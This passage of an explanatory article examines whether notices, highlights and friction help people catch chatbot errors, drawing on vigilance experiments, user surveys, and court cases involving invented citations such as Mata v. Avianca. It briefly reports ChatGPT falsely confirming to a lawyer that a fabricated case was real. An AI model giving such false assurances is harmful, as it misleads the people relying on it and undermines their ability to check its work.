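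In several of the experiments with AI answers, at least half of the answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. In a product whose answers are wrong one time in a hundred, people shown the same notice or marks might catch a smaller share of the errors. None of the reading experiments tested this by varying the error rate.

A more accurate chatbot is still better for its users. With Wolfe's figures, people looking at 1,000 images would miss 35 tools if 500 were present and three if only ten were. But a company that halves its chatbot's error rate should not expect users to miss half as many errors.

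In the follow-up experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback were a partial remedy, keeping people alert during later periods when targets were rare. A workplace could try the same with text by giving staff passages full of known errors and telling them which ones they missed. The practice passages would have to stay out of real documents.

### What users say about checking

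According to Ryser and colleagues, a worldwide study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. They also cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI content (27% in Germany).

Low rates of checking do not by themselves prove carelessness. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten their own email has little to verify, and these figures do not separate such uses from medical or financial questions. Surveys also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

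Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 82% had heard that chatbots can invent facts and 68% had noticed it happening. About half (49%) said that such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the participants may know more about AI than most users.

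Some participants said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. This is sensible, but it works only if people can tell beforehand when an error would matter.

Among the people who had noticed invented facts, 58% said that poor quality had alerted them. This is worrying because readers tend to miss well-written errors. Participants who had not noticed any invented facts cannot know how many they overlooked. One said that they had not noticed any errors but could not rule them out.

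An example can make the risk feel more real than a general notice does. The survey included an invented answer, and some participants who had not known about the problem seem to have lost trust immediately. One said it made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. The survey did not follow these participants over time, so we do not know whether they checked more afterward.

### Invented citations in court

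Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, but some have filed text from a chatbot without checking it. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for submitting fake court decisions from ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation.

To catch these errors, the lawyers needed to look up the cases in a legal database, which usually takes a few minutes. Under American federal rules, a lawyer's signature already certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. Some judges have also asked lawyers to certify that they have checked any text from AI. A lawyer can sign such a certificate without opening any of the cases, so it works only if the threat of punishment makes lawyers check.

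Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by late 2025, including many brought by people without a lawyer. These case reports can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody knows how many documents people have filed with AI's help. For example, 500 failures would be 1% of 50,000 documents but only 0.01% of five million.

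The count also depends on who checks the citations. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's, so courts probably discover more of these errors than most workplaces would. A rising count could mean that more people use AI, that judges have become more alert or that lawyers check less. We can't use it to judge whether warnings or certificates reduce the number of false citations.

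### Whether friction drives people away

There is little evidence that friction makes users leave, although this is a common argument against it. People who dislike an added step may put up with it, find a way round it, switch it off or change to another product. Most of the experiments measured only the dislike, usually by asking people for ratings at the end of a session.

Ratings also vary between studies. First-person expressions of doubt put people off in Kim's experiment, but the forced steps in Buçinca's did not reliably do so. In two experiments by Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), people preferred answers with highlighted phrases. Accenture's staff were as willing to use AI tools with marks as without them, but they were using the tool for an assigned task and could not choose a competitor.

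Microsoft's feedback is the closest thing here to evidence from customers. Some people complained that the notice was distracting, and others that it was too easy to miss. Complaints are much weaker evidence than cancelled subscriptions, and Microsoft has not publicly linked the two.

In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher not involved in the disclaimer study, who thinks that dropping disclaimers increases usage by making people worry less. That may well be true, but it is his opinion rather than a measured result. Errors may also drive people away. After seeing the invented answer in Ryser's survey, one person wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether. A checking step that prevents such errors could annoy some users but keep others.

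None of the AI experiments described here followed users for months to see whether friction made them leave. A suitable trial would randomly assign users to different notices or steps, then record how many errors they accepted and how many still used the product several months later. If 80% of users normally stay, a trial with about 6,500 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 78%. Most university experiments are far smaller, but a company with millions of users could easily run one this size. Companies may already have run such tests privately, since they routinely compare versions of their products.

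The results still might not apply to workplaces. Employees often cannot stop using the chatbot their employer has chosen, but they can copy a question into a personal account on another one. The official tool would then seem to have kept its users, even though the answers they relied on had none of its checks.
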